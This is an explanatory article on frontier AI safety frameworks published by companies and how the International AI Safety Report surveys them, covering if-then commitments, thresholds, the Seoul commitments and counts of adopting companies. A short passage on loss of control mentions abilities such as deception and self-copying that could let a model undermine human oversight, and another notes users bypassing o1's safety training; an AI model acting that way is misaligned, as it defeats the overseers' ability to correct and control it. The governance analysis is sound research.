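# Company safety frameworks for frontier AI as surveyed by the International AI Safety Report

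## What the Report is and what a company safety framework is

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that develops highly capable AI models sets out how it will test them for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds any. "Frontier" models are roughly as capable as the best existing ones, or more so. The first frameworks appeared in 2023, and by late 2025 at least twelve companies had published or announced one. The International AI Safety Report, a series of scientific reviews chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes a survey of what companies promise in their frameworks, how the promises differ, and how far outsiders can tell whether companies keep them.

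### The International AI Safety Report

The series ("the Report" for short) goes back to the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, the countries attending agreed to support an independent "State of the Science" report, according to the chair's statement issued by the UK government. The UK commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, to lead it. The report would bring together existing research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it brings and how people can reduce them. The work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science for governments, inspired the project, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded.

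An interim report came out in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul, and the first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before a third summit in Paris. After the writing ended on 5 December 2024, OpenAI released early test results for a model called o3, which were well above those of any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, added a Chair's note about the model.

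Key Updates are short reports published between full editions. The First Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, explains that a single yearly publication could not keep pace with AI. It covers capabilities and risks. The Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) followed in November and covers safeguards and risk management, including the companies' frameworks. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. It has a narrower scope than the first, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks that arise with the most capable systems. Frameworks take up a few pages of its chapter on risk management.

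Under the procedures that the UK government published for the first editions, the Chair makes the final decisions on the Report's scope, writers and content, including its wording. The writers come mostly from universities and research institutes. Governments and international organisations nominate members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which gives only technical feedback on the drafts. For the January 2025 edition, the nominators were 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies) and the United Nations. The 2026 edition has the same list without the United States, which had nominated a Commerce Department official for the 2025 edition. Neither the panel's members nor their governments endorse any particular policy by taking part.

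The Report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma": if they act early, they may lock in measures that do not work, and if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Report sets out the evidence and leaves the decision to policymakers. Its pages on frameworks describe what companies have promised and how good the evidence about those promises is. They do not rank companies or advise governments on whether to make frameworks compulsory.

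The 2026 edition went through two rounds of review. Outside specialists first read early drafts of the parts in their fields. A consolidated draft then went to the advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers that included Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, and to reviewers from civil society and industry. The writers considered the comments and adopted those they thought appropriate. The UK government described a similar review on its page for the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and stated that neither industry nor governments influenced the content.

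Eighteen organisations reviewed the 2026 edition as industry reviewers. They include eight of the twelve companies whose frameworks the edition describes: Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. The other four companies, Amazon, Magic, Nvidia and xAI, are not listed as reviewers. All eight except Naver and OpenAI also reviewed the January 2025 edition.

Some of the Report's writers have studied company frameworks themselves, and the 2026 edition cites their research. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, led a chapter of that edition and co-wrote several studies in its reference list, including *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford, who led another chapter, co-wrote *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*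 (2025) with Buhl and Masterson. The edition's own account of the frameworks draws repeatedly on that comparison. The reference list marks with an asterisk every work that was published by an AI company or written mostly by people affiliated with AI companies, so readers can see when a statement about a company's practice rests on the company's own document.

### What is in a framework

In their 2026 glossary, Bengio and colleagues define a Frontier AI Safety Framework as a set of protocols specifying the safety or security measures a developer will take when its systems reach predefined thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all fit this definition. The January 2025 glossary defined "Responsible Scaling Policy" in much the same way. A framework is a standing policy that covers a company's existing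 and future models, and companies revise it from time to time under a new version number.

Most frameworks are based on if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model reaches this threshold, then we will take these measures". For example, a company may worry that some future model could help a novice build a biological weapon, but not know which model will be the first capable of this. Strict protections cost money and hinder legitimate biologists, so the company would rather not apply them to every model from the start. Instead, it promises to apply them if a model reaches the threshold.

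The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the company sets in advance. In this case, the threshold might be that the model meaningfully helps people without specialist training make and use such a weapon. The company then has to find out whether a model has reached it. It can put questions to the model and score the answers, or bring in a red team, a group of people who act as attackers and search for ways to misuse the model. It can also run an uplift study, in which some participants attempt a task with the model while others have only, say, the internet. The difference between the two groups' results measures how much the model helps.

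The "then" consists of mitigations, which are measures that lower risk. For this example, Bengio and colleagues list enhanced security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. Security matters because a thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without any of the company's protections. Deployment controls include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and rules that restrict access to users the company has vetted. A company can also promise more drastic measures, such as delaying the release or halting development.

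Mitigations rarely remove a risk altogether. For example, users can sometimes get past a safeguard by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. The risk that remains after mitigation is called residual risk, and frameworks commonly include a promise to assess it. The company therefore assesses the model before mitigation to find out what it can do, and again afterwards to find out how much harm that ability could still cause. It may present the result of the second assessment as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases.

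A company can treat the "if" as met when it cannot rule out a danger, even without a firm finding. In the Second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models during 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

A risk threshold, by contrast, limits risk, which the Report's glossary defines as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A hypothetical example is a rule that a model must not add more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. Two copies of the same model have the same capabilities, so a capability threshold treats them alike. A risk threshold may treat them differently if a company offers one to a few hundred vetted laboratories and lets anybody download the other, because the two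 copies can then pose very different risks.

Why, then, do companies mostly work with capabilities? Bengio, in the January 2025 edition, gives the main reason, which is that capabilities are to some extent observable and measurable. The same passage adds a warning that a capability assessment is not a full risk assessment. Estimating risk directly means estimating how many people would try to misuse a model, how far they would get and what would stop them, and for AI those figures are hard to come by. In nuclear power some regulators do require it: reactor operators must calculate the probability of certain accidents and keep it below a stated limit. There a public body decides how much risk is acceptable. With a framework, that judgement is largely the company's own. (The Report's usage is not perfectly tidy here. In the 2026 edition "risk thresholds" also takes in limits that developers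 set partly by capability or by the computing power that went into a model.)

### Documents that resemble a framework

AI companies publish many policies and reports that are easy to confuse. A system card, or model card, accompanies a particular model and describes how the company trained and tested it, the test results and the model's limitations. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, contains the company's general plan for dealing with dangerous capabilities, while the GPT-5 system card records what OpenAI did and found for GPT-5. A system card is often the only place where outsiders can look for signs that a company carried out its plan.

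A usage policy (or "acceptable use policy") sets rules for customers rather than the company. A customer who asks a model for help with a weapon breaks the policy, and the company may well promise in its framework to detect and ban people who do so.

Company safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, unlike laws, which bind companies and can be enforced by public authorities. Even the companies that promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish a framework kept the choice of thresholds and measures largely to themselves, and a company can rewrite a framework it finds inconvenient. The distinction between frameworks and law has since blurred, because a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of this practice into law. California's SB 53, for example, sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks. Such a statute can require a company to publish a framework without making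 the framework itself a law.

### Adherence and effectiveness

Adherence is whether a company does what it promised in its framework, such as running tests before release and holding the model back when the results call for it. Effectiveness is whether doing those things lowers the risk of harm. Adherence does not guarantee effectiveness, because a company can run every test it promised and still miss the ability it was looking for. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on adherence or effectiveness.

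## From the first company policies to the January 2025 report

Anthropic published the first company framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, a few weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. OpenAI followed in December with the Preparedness Framework, which it labelled a beta version, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, an American start-up that builds models for writing software, published theirs later that year.

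The idea was only slightly older than the documents. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed it during 2023 with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, also credits the researcher Paul Christiano and the UK government, which put "responsible capability scaling" on the agenda at Bletchley.

### What the if-then form was for

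Karnofsky explained the reasoning a year later in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He wrote as an advocate who had privately encouraged companies to adopt such commitments. The difficulty he describes is mostly about timing. In 2024 the best models probably could not help a novice build a weapon of mass destruction, and nobody could say when a later model would. People who expected that ability soon wanted strong protections soon, while those who thought it was decades away or would never come saw such protections mainly as a burden.

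Both groups can accept a conditional promise. The first expects the condition to be met before long and the protections to follow, while the second expects the company to run some tests, find nothing and carry on. They only need to agree on what should happen if a model turns out to have the ability, which is easier than agreeing on a forecast.

A company can also use the promise to plan its preparations. Protecting a model from professional thieves, or making its refusals hold up against determined users, can take years. A company that has written down when it will need these protections can estimate when its models will reach that point and hire accordingly. Anthropic reported that its security team and several others "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready.

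Karnofsky's worked example is more exact than most of what the companies had published. His tripwire (his word for a capability threshold) is a model that could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. Once a model can do this, the company may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such coaching from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A company that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or keep the model.

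Testing this directly would require volunteers to build and release a real weapon, so testers need substitutes. They can ask participants to carry out the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless pathogen, which is informative but slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play a future model, answering participants' questions in a chat, and then turn the transcripts into automatic tests. The cheapest method, and the usual one in 2024, was to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

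Such questions are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be dangerous. A good score is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because the model may have memorised similar material or may fail at the harder parts of the work. Karnofsky suggested adding a buffer by starting protections when tests show a model approaching the tripwire. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did much the same in 2025, when they strengthened their safeguards without proof that their models were dangerous.

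Karnofsky described the work as "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that it might not be ready if extremely dangerous abilities arrived within a few years. The form suits sudden catastrophes that a company can try to prevent, but fits poorly with harms that build up through many small incidents. He did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and he thought regulators should eventually be stricter with companies than companies would be with themselves.

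Another problem was rivals that made no commitments. Karnofsky proposed an escape clause that would let a company drop its commitments if a competitor that did not follow them was close to building a more capable model. Such a clause makes it easier for a careful company to sign, but it weakens the commitments when competition is most intense, which is when people outside the company would most want them to hold.

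### How the first frameworks worked

Anthropic modeled its policy on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. Its AI Safety Levels (ASL) require stricter measures for models with more dangerous abilities. In the 2023 version, a model reached ASL-3 if, among other things, it could "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", and Anthropic said it would look first at bioweapons. Anthropic then had to protect the model's weights well enough that non-state attackers would probably fail to steal them and even a state would have to spend heavily to do so. It promised to pause deployment and development where necessary to meet these requirements.

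OpenAI graded its models before and after mitigation as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, including CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. It could deploy a model only if the grade after mitigation was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or lower. A model that was dangerous before mitigation could therefore still be released if safeguards lowered its grade enough. If the grade before mitigation was high, OpenAI had to strengthen its protection of the model's weights.

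The first version of Google DeepMind's framework defined "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model might pose severe risks, and listed security and deployment measures of increasing strength. It did not specify which measures each level required, which the company would decide case by case and intended to settle in a later version. Its promise to stop was also looser. If a model's capabilities outpaced the protections, Google DeepMind would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early warning tests.

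In 2024, these three were the only detailed public examples that METR could list in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and they already differed on how binding a company's commitments should be.

### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, the governments of the UK and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

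The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered clauses. Under clause I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They are to consider what a model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the mitigations work.

Under Clause II, companies set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and check how close their models are to them. They have to explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. They should also take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate".

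A definition at the end of the document makes this looser than the demand for risk thresholds it sounds like. Companies may define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting or other relevant factors. The three existing frameworks, which all relied mainly on capabilities, could therefore qualify. The definition also adds one firm requirement, that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

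Under clause III, companies explain how they will choose and apply mitigations, including security for unreleased weights, to keep risks within the thresholds. Under clause IV, they set out in advance the explicit steps they will take if a model reaches or passes a threshold. They continue to develop and deploy the model only if they judge that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve this, they commit not to develop or deploy the model.

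The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, described this as a commitment not to develop or deploy models whose risks companies could not sufficiently mitigate. That summary is fair, but it omits that each company sets its own threshold, measures the risk and judges whether the mitigations are enough. A company that sets its threshold very high can keep the commitment without ever halting development or deployment.

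Under the remaining clauses, companies agree to invest in better ways to assess and mitigate risks (V) and to assign people and resources to carry out their commitments (VI). They agree to publish how they are implementing the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit (VII). They also agree to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it (VIII), which, read literally, allows a company to answer that no outsider takes part.

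A passage before the clauses lets companies change their approach as the science develops, as long as they say so publicly and give reasons. The text sets no penalty for a company that misses the deadline or breaks its own framework. Earlier promises gave some reason for caution. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access.

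At Seoul, 27 nations made their own commitment to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, including the point at which a model's abilities could pose severe risks without appropriate mitigation (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). If they had done so quickly, companies would have had an external standard to compare their own thresholds against.

Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, also signed later. The UK government added them to its list on 7 February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported, days before the Paris summit at which the frameworks were due. Many frameworks came out around or after that deadline, and the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

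### Pledges by Chinese companies

Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments. The drafters had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cautions that their absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed a separate set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. An industry alliance under the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, a think tank, organised them.

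AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the Chinese text as closely mirroring the Seoul commitments. Both commit companies to red-teaming for severe threats, being open about what models can and cannot do, and setting up internal structures responsible for safety. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) summarises the Chinese pledges as safety teams, rigorous testing, data protection, secure infrastructure, transparency and safety research. The summary does not include the distinctive parts of the Seoul text, the thresholds for intolerable risk and the promise to stop when a company cannot stay below them.

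### The January 2025 edition

The January 2025 edition was finished two months before the Seoul deadline, when most of the frameworks that companies had promised did not exist yet, so it covers them only briefly. It discusses them mainly as a possible answer to the evidence dilemma and as one item in a long table of ways to manage risk.

Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma to speed. When a risk emerges quickly, preparing for it in advance is more useful, but there is less evidence to justify doing so. Students' use of AI to cheat went from negligible to widespread within a year, which left schools little time to react. Dangerous abilities could arrive as abruptly. On SWE-Bench, a test in which models fix real software bugs, the top score rose from 26% to 42% in the months between the interim report and the January edition.

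The executive summary then presents the "early warning systems" and risk management frameworks that companies and governments had begun to build as a possible way to ease the dilemma. Some use if-then commitments, in which new evidence of risk triggers specific mitigations, so a company can release its model unless a test reveals a problem. Others require the developer to show that a new model is safe before releasing it, as with a safety case. The choice matters most when the tests are poor, because an inconclusive result permits release under an if-then commitment but blocks it when the developer must first show safety.

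Governments could use the same approach. A group of researchers had proposed a blueprint for AI policy that would pair possible developments, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. Transformer pointed out how much this resembled the companies' if-then commitments.

In the chapter on risk management, Bengio and colleagues list if-then commitments among the methods of mitigation, alongside safety cases, staged release and defence in depth (several independent layers of protection, so that one can fail without disaster). They write that "some companies" use such commitments in the form of responsible scaling policies or similar frameworks. The chapter's overview names no company, but it cites three documents: OpenAI's 2023 beta framework, the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy. It does not cite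 Naver's or Magic's frameworks.

The overview's one example of a threshold comes from Anthropic's policy. The company had committed to putting several layers of defence in place as soon as a model could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical background in obtaining, making or using CBRN weapons. This is much more specific than Anthropic's 2023 wording because it specifies who receives the help and what they do with it, although the company still has plenty of room to interpret "significantly".

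Bengio and colleagues also cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks in the edition's discussion of loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. The frameworks are among the sources for a list of abilities that could let a model undermine human oversight, such as deception and making copies of itself, and serve there as evidence of what researchers thought worth testing for.

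According to the key findings, "one major AI company" had raised its assessment of the biological risk from its best model from low to medium after new tests. These grades match those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which still allowed a model rated medium to go on sale.

### Thresholds and evidence in the January account

Bengio and colleagues describe capability thresholds as "voluntary" and increasingly common among developers. Developers often decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, though the report notes that policymakers can offer guidance and set restrictions.

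Besides capability and risk thresholds, the edition covers compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computing power used to train a model. This figure is easy to measure long before any harm could occur, but it is an unreliable guide to danger. Bengio and colleagues suggest that future thresholds might also depend on the number of users, the kinds of data a model can handle, and the size and quality of its training data.

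Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues explain why a threshold should stay fixed. A company might judge each new model by how much risk it adds to what is already available. Models that each add only a little risk would look harmless, but after enough releases the total may be unacceptable. They compare this to the frog in slowly heating water, and propose a stable limit on tolerable risk against which a company or regulator can compare the increments.

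They did not say where to put the limit, but they listed "What are sensible risk thresholds to trigger mitigations?" among the questions on which, they said, researchers broadly agree that progress would help. Eight months earlier, 27 nations had agreed to work on shared thresholds. Companies had not settled the question by the end of 2025 either. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all the companies it reviewed below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

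The January edition is cautious about whether these measures work. Most of the risk management efforts it covers were "not yet validated, standardised, or widely used", and practice varied among the leading companies. It lists how much such measures reduce risk in real conditions as one of the main gaps in the evidence. This doubt applies to nearly every method in the chapter, but more to company frameworks than to most, because they rely on tests to trigger them.

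The edition criticizes the tests more directly, describing an "evaluation gap" in which safety evaluations were not thorough enough to meet the commitments companies had already made. Users found ways around the safety training of OpenAI's o1 within days of its release. Some companies had given evaluators only several days with a new model before releasing it. Even careful testing that finds nothing does not show that a danger is unlikely. This is a serious problem for if-then commitments, because even a sincere company will not take the measures it promised if its tests miss the ability that should trigger them.

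Companies may also have reasons to look less hard for risks. Training a leading model costs a great deal and serving each additional customer costs little, so a developer that gets ahead can take much of the market. Bengio and colleagues argue that this can reward cutting corners on safety and make it hard for one company to commit to strict standards alone. Their argument rests on economic theory and on other industries, such as early commercial aviation, where thin profits sometimes led airlines to skimp on safety procedures. They acknowledge that direct studies of safety investment in AI were lacking, and that an unsafe release could damage a company's reputation.

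*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) had less material to draw on because it preceded the companies' responses to the Seoul commitments, when at most three frameworks existed. A foreword stressed the gaps in knowledge and the hope that research and policy work would close them. The January edition reorganised the material to be more useful to policymakers, setting out evidence gaps and key challenges for each topic. It also reported some progress since May, with growing efforts to standardise how developers assess and reduce risk, and a published pre-release evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes.

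## How the count reached twelve companies in 2025

Five companies had a framework at the start of 2025. In November, the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 that had "published or announced" one, and reported that over half of the announcements came in 2025. A footnote lists the companies, and the table below orders them by the date each company released the first version of its framework.

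| Company | Framework | First published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2024 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 |
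| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025 (draft) |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | By March 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | By March 2025 |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 |

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) gives the months for the first four companies, and the reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the year for Naver. The firmest evidence for G42, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia is their inclusion in a list that METR published in March 2025.

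Five of the twelve frameworks date from 2023 or 2024, so the other seven, over half the total, must date from 2025. Twelve is 2.4 times five, so the count "more than doubled". The *Grading Rubric* paper counted only four frameworks in September 2024, leaving out Naver's, but "more than doubled" is also true starting from four.

### The burst around the Paris summit

All seven newcomers had signed the Seoul commitments, so their frameworks were due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Meta released its framework the week before. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, welcomed Meta's acknowledgement that some models may be too dangerous to release. It also noted that Meta's move was not entirely voluntary, because the company had made the commitment in Seoul. Nvidia, a late signatory, had published a framework by March.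 The xAI draft that METR links to is dated 20 February.

Companies took sixteen months, from September 2023 to the end of 2024, to produce the first five frameworks, and at most three months to produce the next seven. METR listed the same twelve companies in December 2025 as in March, so the whole increase in 2025 came in the first quarter. "More than doubled in 2025" is therefore accurate, but it could easily suggest that the practice spread throughout the year. Elsewhere in the Key Update, Bengio and colleagues write that the number has more than doubled "since early 2025", which is true only if "early" means before the summit.

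The deadline is the most plausible explanation for this pattern. It may not be the only one, because the EU's AI Office was drafting a code of practice for developers in the same months, which gave companies reason to write something down before the European rules were final. But after the EU published its code in July 2025, no more companies joined METR's list that year.

The first results drew some criticism in Paris. *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025) quoted Lisa Soder, a researcher at the policy organisation Interface, who complained of phrases such as "we may decide" to share information with governments. She thought this was not enough for citizens or governments and wanted the commitments put into law. The documents that companies produced for the same deadline also covered rather different subjects. Sara Hooker, then Cohere's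 vice president of research, told the same audience that her company had concentrated on privacy, security, data and multilingual impact, while others were more focused on "maybe more sci fi, long-term risks".

### Several versions of one number

For its count, the Key Update cites METR, so the Report's figure depends on METR's judgement of what qualifies.

The Key Update refers to "at least 12" companies with frameworks in its highlights, 12 that "reportedly" have them in a later summary, and at least 12 that "published or announced" them in the main text. METR had linked to a document from each of the twelve in March, so none had merely promised a framework, as "announced" could suggest. "Reportedly" is also more cautious than necessary, since anyone can open the documents.

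"At least" is a useful qualification because some cases are borderline. METR mentions in a footnote that IBM and Samsung published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul commitments, but it leaves them out of the twelve without explaining why. Including them would bring the count to fourteen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, refers to "more than a dozen" leading firms with frameworks in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), though it names only its six members.

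METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve documents, all but those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. The threshold is the "if" in an if-then commitment, so a reader who considers it essential would count nine companies. Twelve is a reasonable middle figure, but the count depends on what one requires of a framework.

However, according to the summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, 12 companies "published or updated" their frameworks in 2025. Seven companies published their first that year, and three of the five with older frameworks issued new versions. By December, METR listed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's.

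That makes ten companies, and leaves Magic and Naver. Both published their frameworks in 2024, and METR lists no new version of either. Its December 2025 list has the same titles and risks for both as its March list, without version numbers. Both documents are web pages, so either company could have changed the text without giving it a new number. Without evidence that one of them did, the supported figure for "published or updated" is ten. Twelve is probably the total number of companies with a framework, used by mistake for the number that published or updated one in 2025.

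The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a short government summary, wrongly lists as a key finding that 12 companies published their frameworks in 2025. Bengio and colleagues wrote only that over half of the 12 did. The department revised the page in June 2026 without correcting the sentence, so a policymaker who relies on the summary will think that the number of companies with published frameworks rose from zero to 12 in a single year.

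### Signatories without a framework

Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by February 2025, including all twelve that have a framework. The other eight are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that all eight failed to honour their commitment, including the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai). This seems too harsh on IBM and Samsung, given the documents in METR's footnote. It would be fairer to say that six published nothing comparable and to treat those two as disputed.

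The 2026 edition makes the number of signatories without a published framework look smaller than it is. It mentions the 16 companies that signed in May 2024 but not the four that joined in February 2025, although two of those four, Magic and Nvidia, are in its table of frameworks. A reader who subtracts the 12 companies with frameworks from the 16 would conclude that only four signatories had not published one.

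IBM and Mistral had also signed the EU's code of practice by December 2025. Under the code, developers draw up a "Safety and Security Framework" before they put a model covered by its safety provisions on the European market. Signing gives both companies another reason to write a framework, but it does not show that either has done so.

Although the three Chinese companies have been silent, two other organizations in China, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. Its "yellow lines" serve as early warnings, and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line adds protections and oversight before going further. If the model crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict further development or release. One red line concerns models that make it easier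 to acquire and spread harmful biological agents, and the framework names specific tests of biological knowledge to check for this.

This is much closer in structure to the frameworks of Anthropic or Google DeepMind than to the pledges that Chinese companies signed through their industry alliance in December 2024. But the two organisations offered it as an example for developers to adopt, and no Chinese company appears on METR's list.

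The alliance's pledges have moved a little in the same direction. In a revised text of July 2025, the alliance asks companies to strengthen their assessment of how people could misuse AI "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed it. Publishing the results of risk evaluations is still uncommon, however. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had done so. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the evaluations.

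DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so it is not one of the eight signatories that broke their promise. That count leaves out every company that made no promise, and some of these are important. The 2026 edition gives twelve examples of general-purpose language systems. Companies on METR's list built four of them: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cohere's Command A, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. The other eight include DeepSeek-V3.2, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. These examples are illustrations rather than a sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how much of the industry the frameworks cover. Still, the count of twelve companies with frameworks does not mean that nearly all capable models come from those companies.

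### The count in late 2026

METR's December 2025 figure of twelve is still the latest firm count. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI "published and updated fuller frameworks" as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. All five were already on METR's list, so this does not raise the count. In a June 2026 conference paper, Zhang and colleagues also use the December figure and still describe the three Chinese signatories as not having published frameworks.

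Neither publication records a first framework from any of the eight, so "at least twelve" is the best-supported figure for late 2026, though the actual number may be higher. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required every large frontier developer it covers to publish a framework, whether or not the company signed the Seoul commitments.

Even an exact count would only measure adoption. Adoption has some value because outsiders can hold a company to a policy it has published, but the count gives every framework the same weight. In March 2025, METR looked for nine common elements in each framework and found all nine in Anthropic's and OpenAI's but only three in Cohere's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the same twelve companies and found a median score of about 18%.

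The number also does not change when a company weakens its promises. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic still counts as one of the twelve because it still has a published framework.

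## What the frameworks have in common

The Second Key Update lists four elements that frameworks commonly include: tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities, capability thresholds, security for the model's weights, and mitigations that range from restricting access to pausing development or deployment. METR divides similar material into nine elements, and in December 2025 it counted how many of the twelve published frameworks contain each one.

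| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
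| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Plan for updating the framework | 12 | None |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements in their frameworks. Cohere has the fewest, with four. Only seven companies say they will try to draw out a model's full abilities when they test it, which makes this the least common element in METR's count, although the Key Update lists it first. This is a serious gap because every later decision depends on the test results.

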